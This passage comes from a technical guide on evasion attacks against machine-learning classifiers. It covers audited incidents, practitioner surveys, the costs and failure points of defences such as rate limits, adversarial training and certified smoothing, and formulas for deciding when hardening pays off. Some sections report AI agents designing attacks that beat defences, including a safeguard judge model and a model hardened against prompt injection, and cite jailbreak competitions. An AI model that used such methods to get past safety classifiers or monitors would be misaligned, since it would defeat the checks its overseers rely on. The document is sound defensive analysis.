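| Cylance's antivirus product | Evasion | No confirmed criminal use |
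| Proofpoint's email filter | Evasion | Goal not achieved, no confirmed criminal use |
| Sticker on a hat | Evasion | Academic setting, goal not achieved, easier alternative |
| Sound that defeats voice identification | Evasion | Academic setting, goal not achieved, preventable by ordinary measures |
| Chinese tax fraud | Evasion | Preventable by ordinary measures |
| Copy of a translation model | Model theft | Academic setting, no malice, goal not achieved |
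| Exposed data and code of a face recognition service | Data leak | No confirmed criminal use |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Copying | None |

Five of the eight cases involved evasion, and criminals carried out only one of those five, the tax fraud. The voice attack succeeded in a laboratory, but it appeared to need a room of known size and a fixed distance between the speaker and the microphone. A rule that accepted calls only from registered phones would have added another barrier.

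Some of the reservations are about whether an attack could have been prevented, not whether it was realistic. The tax office could have asked for fingerprints or registration in person, but the theft still happened. The judgement that the Proofpoint attack carried little risk relies on the company's own account of its other defences. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out by hand, which excluded the kind of low-effort trick that Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages.

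The audit is good evidence that a catalogue entry labelled "real-world" may not describe a crime. Operators cannot use it to estimate how often evasion happens, because the catalogue includes only cases that someone discovered and wrote up. Ordinary spam, probably the most common form of evasion, is not among the eight cases.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can include incidents that never became public. Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity and five in healthcare. Ten of the 28 said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

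Few of the organisations were prepared for such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) mentions a recent survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. This is probably the same survey, since the percentages match and Anderson also worked at Microsoft, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

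The interviews measured worry and preparation, not the number of attacks. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners directly whether they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said yes, but most of their descriptions did not concern attacks on a model:

| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
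| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

One of the three evasion reports concerned people who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances of a job. The other two concerned driverless cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Between one and 12 of the 139 respondents (0.7% to 8.6%) described evasion, depending on how one counts the doubtful and unclear answers. This range may still miss cases, because the practitioner whose users shared ways around the abuse filters mentioned this only when answering a different question.

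Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents for both surveys through personal contacts and online communities, so neither survey is a random sample of operators. The respondents worked mainly in Europe and North America. The larger survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its figures give little idea of the risk to organisations that have since begun using language models as judges.

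### Few attacks or poor detection

An operator learns of an attack only if someone notices the wrong answer, recognises that a person caused it and reports it. Three reports in a year could come from three attacks that were all noticed, or from 300 attacks of which staff noticed 1%. A successful evasion is easy to overlook because it looks like a normal decision in the log.

There is some evidence that operators detect attacks poorly. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 respondents to their 2023 survey how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers centred on 50 on a scale from 1 to 100 and were too uninformative to use. Grosse and colleagues also suggest that attacks may be rare because many operators give outsiders too little access. Attacks may go unnoticed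 on some systems and be rare on others.

An operator can find out which applies by checking decisions at random. Raff and colleagues recommend this because it gives an upper limit for the share of decisions that could be attacks. Suppose the phone insurer investigates 1,000 randomly chosen claims and finds no payment for a faked photograph. By the 3/*n* rule, wrong payments probably make up less than 0.3% of claims, or 150 a year, which would rule out the upper part of the original range of 50 to 300. The audit is informative only if the investigators can recognise a good fake, so they might need to see the phone.

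The insurer could also plant its own fakes. If the classifier accepts 20 of them and the usual checks catch two, real evasions may be about ten times as common as the incidents on record. With so few planted cases, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 3 to 80. It could be even higher if real evaders make better fakes than the insurer's staff.

### How estimates go out of date

An estimate can become too low even if the model stays the same. If the supplier publishes the model, as Google did with Magika, an evader can switch from guessing to a white-box attack. If the insurer raises its automatic payment from $200 to $2,000, it can no longer rely much on fraud rates from the old scheme to predict how many customers will attempt fraud.

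A model can also become a more attractive target as more organisations adopt it. Raff and colleagues argue that suppliers whose models many customers build into their own software face a special risk, as do governments and banks. An input that fools a widely used model may work on every customer's system, so the attacker's possible gain grows with the number of customers.

Published evidence that a model resists attack also goes out of date. *Agentic AI Security*, a 2025 review of attacks and defences, notes that researchers often undermine defences soon after their release, mainly because few were tested against attackers who know the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analyses have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective.

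AI systems can now do part of the work of attacking a classifier. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the descriptions and code of 75 defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce images that got past each one. One agent broke 75% of the 24 defences that had been simplified for teaching, but only 13% of the 51 taken from real research projects. Another agent, using a stronger model, broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the research ones. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving the agents those papers did not help them much. Developers have released much stronger models since these results came out in March 2025, so 21% is better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

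*Claudini* (2026) reports higher success rates on a different task, in which AI agents designed new white-box attacks on language models. One target was an OpenAI safeguard model, a generative judge that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, their best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a model hardened to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%. The agents mostly recombined published methods and did much worse without a library of them, but an evader can read the same publications.

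*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make attacks economically viable by running many attempts in parallel, even if most of them fail. For example, an attempt with a 2% chance of winning $200 is worth $4 on average before any penalty, which justifies spending ten cents on computing but not $20 on a person's time. An operator who dismissed an attack in 2024 because it took too much skilled work should estimate its cost again, starting with any model that outsiders can download.

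## Controls against evasion, what each costs and where it fails

An attacker who queries a model to find an input that fools it needs access to the model, time for many attempts, and some response to each one. An operator can restrict all three without changing the model. Other controls limit what happens after a wrong answer, or try to make the model harder to fool.

### Slowing the search

The most direct restriction is to accept inputs only from known users. OWASP recommends making users log in and giving each of them access only to the models they need. This reduces the number of potential evaders and links an attack to an account. But many evaders, such as claimants and job applicants, are people the system is meant to serve, and others may steal a customer's password. Honest users have to register and give up some privacy, and some will go elsewhere.

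A rate limit slows down anyone who has access. In OWASP's example, an attack needs 10,000 queries and the operator allows one a minute:

10,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 hours, or about seven days

An evader with 20 accounts can send 20 queries a minute:

10,000 ÷ (20 × 60) ≈ 8.3 hours

OWASP warns that attackers may use several accounts but leaves this out of its example. The effect of the limit also depends on the kind of search:

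| Search | Queries | Time with one account | Time with 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's example | 10,000 | 6.9 days | 8.3 hours |
| Lowd and Meek's quickest search for good words (naive Bayes) | 3,083 | 2.1 days | 2.6 hours |
| Their search for the strongest words (naive Bayes) | 61,982 | 43 days | 2.2 days |
| Trying out a finished patch | 50 | 50 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Preparing a transfer attack | 0 | No delay | No delay |

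OWASP suggests that a week's delay may make the risk acceptable, especially if the operator is also looking for attacks. It also recommends logging every breach of the rate limit, but an evader who sends exactly one query a minute never breaches it, so the log would not reveal the attack during that week.

A daily cap can work better. At 200 queries a day, the search takes 50 days with one account, while an honest customer can upload 200 wedding photographs at once instead of waiting more than three hours. Twenty accounts would still finish in two and a half days, so the operator also has to make accounts hard to open, perhaps by checking identity documents. A cap shared by all users would remove the benefit of opening more accounts, but a single attacker could then use up everyone's allowance. Some services, such as emergency dispatch, can't delay or refuse queries.

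In a transfer attack, the evader develops the input on a surrogate model and sends nothing to the target until the input is finished. The operator can only make the surrogate less accurate, by keeping the target and its training data secret. OWASP's *General controls* also suggests honeypots, fake models or data stores that can expose thieves before they reach the real ones.

Hiding or rounding the model's confidence score removes feedback that guides a query attack. If a small change lowers a fake picture's score from 0.8312 to 0.8309, the evader keeps the change and tries another. If the service rounds both scores to 0.83, the evader can't tell that the change helped. Most users lose little from rounding, but hiding the score entirely can be a problem for a doctor, who may need to know whether a diagnosis scored 0.51 or 0.99. Even without the score, an evader can still search for changes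 that alter the category, though this takes more queries. OWASP therefore calls hidden confidence a fragile defence if the operator relies on it alone.

A query search also leaves a recognizable pattern because each input varies only slightly from earlier ones. An operator can store recent inputs, measure how similar they are, and block anyone who submits many near-copies. OWASP advises comparing inputs over a longer period, since an evader may mix unrelated pictures into the series. An evader can also defeat a check that examines each account separately by spreading the series over several accounts. Comparing inputs from all users can catch this, but it takes more storage and computing and raises false alarms when hundreds of people upload the same joke. Checks within one account can also raise false alarms, for example when a photographer uploads ten shots of the same bride.

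### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

With a second check, an attacker has to fool both. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both. But models trained for the same task tend to make similar errors. If attacks that fool the first filter also fool the second 70% of the time, 14% get through. A second filter also gives honest users a second chance of a false alarm, so two filters that each block 1% of legitimate messages may together block almost 2%.

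The second check is more useful when it relies on something the evader can't easily change. An insurer that pays for cracked phone screens could ask the mobile carrier whether the phone was still in normal use after the supposed accident, but this is weak evidence because many phones with cracked screens still work. A repair shop's inspection would be stronger evidence, unless the shop is part of the fraud.

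Human review can block a wrong decision before it takes effect. If an insurer reviews 50,000 claims a year at three minutes each, the work takes 2,500 hours. Customers also wait longer, and strangers see their photographs. Reviewing only the 10% of claims with inconclusive scores cuts the work to 250 hours, but an evader can keep altering the picture until its score leaves the inconclusive range, so the claim skips review.

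Human review is weakest when the altered image looks convincing or reviewers have to hurry. Most of the tumours that Mirsky and colleagues added to scans misled radiologists, even after the radiologists had learned about the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites research in which people with little time to look also appeared vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

A delay gives people time to notice and cancel a wrong decision. A bank might hold every first payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, which inconveniences an honest customer who needs to pay a builder that day. The delay stops an evader only if the account holder or the bank's staff check the payment before the hold ends. Delay can't be used at all when a decision must be immediate, such as when a driverless car has to brake.

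Delaying the verdict also slows a query search. If each query depends on the previous answer and answers take a day, a search of 10,000 steps takes about 27 years. But many searches can run steps in parallel. Once the spammer in Lowd and Meek's paper had found a message on the decision boundary, the spammer could have tested every dictionary word on it in the same day.

Sometimes the defender can remove the attacker's gain instead. If the insurer paid a repair shop rather than the customer, a customer who faked a crack would get only an unnecessary repair. But honest customers could no longer keep the money and live with the crack, and a dishonest customer could still split the payment with a dishonest shop.

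A random audit compares some of the classifier's decisions with verified labels, which are correct answers obtained in a way the evader could not influence. The insurer might ask customers to send in their phones, for example. If it audits 1% of 50,000 claims, 500 customers have to do this, nearly all of them honest.

A random audit doesn't block individual attacks, and if it checks one claim in 100, someone who fakes a single claim has only a 1% chance of being selected. It is much better at finding a trick that someone uses repeatedly. If a seller posts 1,000 counterfeit listings a day and the marketplace audits listings at the same rate, it will check an average of ten of them on the first day. The seller can't design a listing to avoid random selection, as they could to avoid checks triggered by a classifier's score.

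### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training, the usual way to harden a model, changes the goal of training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each example:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

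Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct category, *δ* the change and ‖*δ*‖ its size. The evader tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, and the engineer tries to solve the minimisation outside them. Engineers can't calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by running an attack such as projected gradient descent on each batch of images. They then adjust the model to classify the altered images correctly. They have to repeat the attack at every training step because each adjustment changes the model's weaknesses.

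Each step of the attack takes about as much computing as one ordinary training update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. A one-step attack only doubles the computing but can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two on a small network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. At the smallest of four limits on the change to each image, a one-step method gave a robust accuracy of 22.7% and a ten-step method 23.8%. At the largest limit, the one-step method gave zero and the ten-step method 4.1%.

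RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and corrects the results when someone finds a stronger attack. The scores below are from April 2026, for attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255. The CIFAR-100 score comes from RobustBench's list for that dataset.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
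| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, early adversarial training (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, highest robust accuracy (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened and ordinary networks combined (2024) | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100, highest robust accuracy (2023) | 75.2% | 42.7% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved a great deal since 2018, but the best model still misclassifies 26% of images under attack. It misclassifies 6% without an attack, so the attack adds about 20 percentage points. Training the model also took 300 million synthetic images on top of the original 50,000 photographs. A company with a few thousand labelled X-rays may be unable to do the same.

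The table's loss of 1.1 percentage points understates how much hardening reduces ordinary accuracy, because the undefended model is a much smaller network than the best hardened one and far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an accuracy figure existed for exactly the same architecture, hardening lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at the limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, a larger set of everyday photographs, it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points at a limit of 4/255.

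These averages include many older models, and the CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models. The best hardened models lose less accuracy, but a drop of a few percentage points can still mean many more errors. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, and the best hardened one makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. An operator should therefore measure the loss against the model they would otherwise use.

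Hardening also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the limit of 8/255 lets an evader alter every one by up to 8 brightness steps. RobustBench has a separate list for a limit on the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With that limit at 0.5, an evader could alter a single value by about 128 steps, which a model hardened against 8-step changes may not resist.

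Neither limit covers a cropped picture, a sticker or a drawn-on rash. For example, Gilmer and colleagues' hardened digit reader failed when they changed the background. Engineers can train a model on several kinds of change, but each kind requires more computation, and an evader can look for one they left out.

### Defences with a proof

A high benchmark score means that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer.

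Randomised smoothing can guarantee, for almost any classifier, that a small enough change to the input won't change the answer. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the input changes slightly, the new range of noisy copies overlaps so much with the old one that a category with a large majority remains the most common answer.

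Suppose the classifier chooses the winning category for at least a share *p₁* of noisy copies and every other category for at most a share *p₂*. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the answer stays the same for every change with a total size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.25, a winning share of 90% and a runner-up share of 10%, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

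This radius is small for a large image. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8/255 gives a total change of about 12.2, or 38 times the guaranteed radius. A total change of 0.32, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by a fifth of a brightness step. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls.

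Classifying 1,000 noisy versions of the picture also takes 1,000 times as much computing as classifying it once. Even then, the operator only estimates the two shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Other certified methods calculate bounds on the network's output. RobustBench includes one such model, from 2020, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. Its accuracy under the best known attacks is 32.64%, so the proven bound is almost exact. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. It is a small network with five layers, and newer methods may do better.

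A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer won't change if changes to the input stay within a set limit. The answer may still be wrong. OWASP also warns that attacks on certified defences exist. An evader can make a change that exceeds the limit but still looks natural, and the classifier may then give a wrong answer that has its own valid certificate.

### Transforming and screening inputs

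An operator can also try to destroy the evader's changes by compressing the image, smoothing it or adding noise before classifying it. This takes far fewer resources than hardening but makes some ordinary pictures harder to classify. To reduce that loss, OWASP describes a system that classifies both the original and a distorted copy. If the two results agree, the system uses the one for the original. If they differ strongly, it uses the one for the distorted copy and can alert staff. Honest users then lose accuracy only when the results conflict, but the operator has to run the model at least twice per image.

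Evaders can use expectation over transformation to prepare for the transformation, as they would for a sticker on a road sign. Some changes survive even without this preparation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) photographed altered images with a phone, and a classifier still got a large share of the photos wrong.

A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples and reject them rather than clean them. It may look for unusual statistics in the image or activity inside the network. OWASP considers general detectors of unusual input often ineffective against evasion, because attackers try to make their input look normal. A detector can miss even a visible patch if camera noise hides the patch's pattern.

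Each detector also produces false positives. If a detector flags 2% of ordinary images and a clinic submits 10,000 of them a year, staff have to examine 200 false alarms. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools both it and the classifier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods.

### Tests by an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may appear to work only because it was tested with attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack around it. The difference matters for *k*-winners-take-all, which OWASP lists among common ways to build a robust model. In each layer of the network, this defence keeps the *k* strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which signals it keeps, so the gradient becomes a poor guide for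 the evader.

An evader who searches without gradients can still find the model's errors. On RobustBench, a model with this defence had 18.5% robust accuracy under the standard attacks. A stronger evaluation, which restarted the Square Attack's random search 30 times, reduced this to 7.4%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive test that reduced the robust accuracy of another model with the same defence to 0.16%.

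Other defences need to be tested with different attacks. One model on the leaderboard adds a block to a network that someone else had already hardened. Its robust accuracy was 71.3% under the standard attacks but 64.2% after testers added attacks prepared on the original network. Another model's robust accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.1% when testers worked around the operator that its developers had added. Bunzel still lists the second model as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, because *VanillaBench* uses the uncorrected score.

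Four published defences near the bottom of the same leaderboard classify at least 89% of ordinary images correctly but have robust accuracies below 2%. Breaking a single defence is now so common that it rarely counts as a research result. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers instead publish attacks that break eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at once.

An operator may struggle to repeat these tests, which require a working copy of the defence. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that described different defences and had published code. They could reproduce the defences from only 46. They could not reproduce the others, mainly because of outdated software and missing instructions, but did not conclude that those papers were wrong.

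One way to expose a bad robustness test is to let the attack change every pixel by any amount. The attack could then replace every picture with the same grey square, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If the reported robust accuracy stays high, the attack has missed errors that must exist.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. For image classifiers, researchers could agree on what counted as a wrong answer and how much an attacker could change an image. After a decade of work, they haven't solved even this simplified problem. With language models, an attacker can submit any text, and researchers may disagree about whether the output is harmful.

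Searching for the worst input is also harder in text than in images. An evader can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount but has to swap one word for another, so gradients are less useful. Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. This weakens adversarial training, which relies on an automatic attack to supply the worst case, and developers mostly train on attacks they already know.

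Evaluation is also less reliable because researchers often use a generative model to judge whether an attack succeeded. That model may miss the same attacks as the filter under test, which would make the filter look nearly perfect. Suppliers also update their models without announcing it, so last month's result may not apply to the current version.

These arguments apply only partly to generative judges. Rando and colleagues mostly discuss jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer has prohibited, and other attacks on general-purpose models. A judge that grades mathematics has a defined task, and anyone can count how often it marks an empty answer correct. But students can still word an answer in countless ways, and the school can't tell when the supplier will change the model.

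Some researchers see more progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have made their models' safeguards much harder to get past, but that human experts and algorithms can still get past them consistently. It cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see little improvement in the worst case. Both views can be true. A safeguard that a skilled attacker can break may still help a forum deter thousands of casual users, but it may not be enough where one skilled attacker could cause a disaster.

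### What changes in a whole product

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, describe what they learned from full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that defences built into models had not substantially improved security in practice, because real attackers are not confined to small changes in pixels. They don't name the products or report success rates, so their account shows what can go wrong but not how often.

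Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. One model might reject invalid inputs before they reach the others. If it fails, the later models process inputs very unlike their training data, and an attacker may gain control of the final decision. Making each model more accurate does not correct faulty code. For example, a door lock might have one model that checks for a live person and another that recognises faces. If the code opens the door whenever the second model is very confident, a good photograph may get someone in even though the first model correctly rejected it.

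The rest of the system can also hinder an attacker. Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even when the attacker knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. They therefore recommend that a system stop processing inputs after several failed attempts. In face recognition, this could lock out an honest user in poor light or let a malicious person lock out someone else. The limit would also do little against an evader who can practise on a complete copy of the system.

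Controlling how images reach the model can also make evasion harder. If a service accepts image files, an evader can change any pixel or substitute a different picture. If the system takes its own pictures with a camera, the evader has to make an object or project an image, which usually takes more skill and equipment. Video makes evasion harder still. In one set of experiments, a physical adversarial example fooled the model in one frame and failed in another. The system can treat such inconsistent answers as a sign of attack, though ordinary movement or bad lighting may also cause them. Requiring live video excludes honest users without a suitable camera, and someone who controls the device may be able to feed it a recording.

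Evtimov and colleagues also recommend rejecting invalid inputs, such as printed road signs shown to a car or recorded speech played to a voice assistant. But the checks they saw were less reliable than the models they protected, partly because developers had too few examples of invalid inputs. A standard dataset for detecting fake or replayed speech had 18,000 recordings, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for recognising spoken commands. For many applications, nobody had clearly defined what a valid input was.

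Replacing a vulnerable model can take a long time because other software depends on its outputs. If a company has stored millions of results from the old model, it may have to run both versions until the new one has processed enough data. Attackers can exploit the known weakness in the meantime. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate defences that engineers could update quickly. But these defences are often models too, and Evtimov and colleagues left open whether a single input can fool both the defence and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner's success against ten detectors suggests that an attacker who knows about the defence can often find such an input.

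## Setting the strength of controls and accepting the remaining risk

Hardening a model reduces successful attacks but causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out when this tradeoff is worthwhile, using a few quantities that an operator can at least estimate.

### The break-even point for a hardened model

Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy on normal inputs, *p* the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. In their first equation, the hardened model fails on attacks only as often as it fails on normal inputs. The two models then cost the same when

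cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Each side adds the cost of errors on normal inputs to the cost of attacks. Dividing by *cₙ* and writing *k* for *cₐ*/*cₙ*, the number of times worse an attack is than an ordinary error, gives

(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − A) and kp(1 − A) from both sides leaves

kpA = z(1 − p + kp)

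z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The hardened model is worthwhile if it loses less accuracy than this. Equation 2, the paper's simplified version, lacks a factor of *z*, and equation 3, which adds the cost of training, has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues has the same errors. Neither error affects the results for *k* = 1.

For a model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives these limits:

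| Share of inputs that are attacks (p) | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error (k) | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.94 points |
| 1% | 100 | 48 points |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.1 point |

In the first row, 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and all of them fool the ordinary model. It also makes 495 mistakes on the other 9,900 inputs, for a total of 595, the same as a hardened model with 94.05% accuracy. The second row is almost the same because attacks are ten times rarer but ten times as harmful, and the result depends mainly on the product of *k* and *p*.

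Nobody would use a model that had lost 48 points of accuracy. In the third row, attacks cause about 95% of the total cost of errors, so the operator should spend heavily on stopping them, though not necessarily by hardening the model.

An operator who already knows how much accuracy hardening would cost can turn the formula round to find how bad an attack would have to be:

k = z(1 − p) / (p(A − z))

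Bunzel found that hardened models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a loss of that size makes hardening worthwhile only when an attack does at least nine times as much harm as an ordinary error. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, an attack has to do about 91 times as much harm.

The assumptions favour hardening. Real attacks often fail against an ordinary model, and hardened models do worse on attacks than on normal inputs. If attacks fool the ordinary model a share *s₀* of the time and the hardened one a share *s₁*, the break-even loss becomes

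z = kp(s₀ − s₁) / (1 − p)

If every attack fools the ordinary model and 30% still fool the hardened one, the limit in the first row falls from 0.95 to 0.71 points. The 30% figure is realistic, since the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassified 26% of images under attack.

The formulas also leave out the cost of training. With *k* = 1, hardening saves *c*(*pA* − *z*) per input, where *c* is the cost of an error. Suppose an error costs $20, 1% of inputs are attacks, and hardening loses half a point of accuracy. Hardening then saves $20 × (0.0095 − 0.005), or 9 cents per input, so an extra $50,000 for training pays off after about 556,000 inputs. A company with 20,000 inputs a year would need about 28 years to recover the money. Raff and colleagues estimate that hardening can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training. Training with a ten-step attack needs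 only about 11 times as much, so an operator should get an estimate for its own model.

Based on this analysis, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening. They add that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because with *k* = 1 the limit is *pA*, which rises with accuracy. Their advice against hardening depends on *p* being small, and they support that with a judgement about which attacks are likely.

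### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. A gray-box attacker knows some but not all details of the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Stealing a model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

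An attack is "realistic" if the attacker could reasonably expect to succeed, and "solvable" if the operator can counter it well without hardening the model. It is "impractical" if getting the necessary information would cost too much, and "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the operator is negligent. For evasion, the attack share is rated "low" for black-box attackers, "medium" for gray-box and close to zero for white-box.

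Raff and colleagues say that they inferred these labels from each scenario and "our judgment" rather than measuring them, and that the grid describes the average company. As evidence for partly informed attackers, they cite work by Richards and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

The white-box column is the easiest to misapply because outsiders can sometimes obtain the model. Anyone could install and study Cylance's antivirus product, and Google had published the model that Gmail used to identify file types. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this in their case studies, where hardening looked most useful if someone had already stolen the company's data or if users had a copy of the software. An operator should therefore check whether outsiders can obtain the model before treating white-box evasion as impractical.

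They also make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models. Governments face hostile states, which have the resources to try many routes at once, and banks face constant attacks because the rewards are high.

Raff and colleagues advise these organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model, harden the models at highest risk and change the surrounding process where that is cheaper. They prefer defences designed for a particular problem to general ones. For example, they cite work on a malware detector in which no feature can count as evidence that a file is harmless, so adding strings from a video game to malware cannot make it look safer.

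For other operators, OWASP recommends starting with the highest risks and the cheapest effective controls, then adjusting settings such as thresholds based on tests and experience in use. Each control that lowers *p* or *k* also reduces how much accuracy is worth giving up for a hardened model, so the operator should repeat the calculation after choosing the cheaper controls.

The next three decisions follow this procedure. All the figures in this table are invented except the skin classifier's accuracy, which is close to that of the classifier Finlayson and colleagues tested.

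| | Skin-photo app | Spam filter: advertisements | Spam filter: phishing | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs a year | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Accuracy (A) | 88% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Attack share (p) | 0.001% | 4% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Cost ratio (k) | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Largest worthwhile loss | 0.0009 points | 0.4 points | 8.9 points | 28 points |

### A skin-photo advice app

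The app tells users whether to see a doctor about a mole they have photographed at home. Only the user receives the answer, so users gain nothing from a wrong one. The remaining potential attackers are competitors and pranksters, and the operator assumes one attack a year from these two groups combined.

The classifier gives about 12,000 wrong answers a year without any attack. At *k* = 1, preventing the one attack expected each year would not justify a single extra ordinary mistake. The estimate of one attack a year is a guess, but the decision doesn't depend on it. If attacks were 100 times as common, or 100 times as harmful, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting would still be only 0.09 percentage points.

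The worst harm is a false reassurance that delays treatment for melanoma. This could kill someone, so the operator records it separately. However, almost all false reassurances would come from ordinary mistakes, and hardening the model against attacks would probably add to them. The operator benefits more from training on a wider range of skin and cameras, setting the threshold so that doubtful cases go to a doctor, and telling users to have any changing mole examined whatever the result. Encrypted uploads and protected accounts make it hard for someone else to swap a user's photograph.

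The operator accepts the remaining risk that a determined person could fool the app, and does not harden the model. This decision does not cover the 12,000 ordinary errors, which need their own assessment. The operator should reconsider if an insurer starts paying claims based on the app's answer, if the answer can be used to get a prescription or sick leave, or if anyone finds a case of tampering. A hardened model that lost no accuracy would also be a reason to reconsider, since lost accuracy is the main drawback of hardening.

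### A company's spam filter

The company receives a million emails a year, and spammers have crafted 40,000 of them to pass the filter. Spammers have a steady motive and can try again at almost no cost, so the company treats evasion as certain. It has to decide how much it matters when one of these emails is delivered.

Hardening a spam filter against advertisements justifies only a very small loss of accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues counted a legitimate email in the junk folder as ten times as bad as a delivered piece of spam. If most ordinary errors are legitimate emails sent to junk, *k* is about 0.1. Hardening the filter would then justify losing at most 0.4 points of accuracy, even if all 40,000 advertisements got through the existing one.

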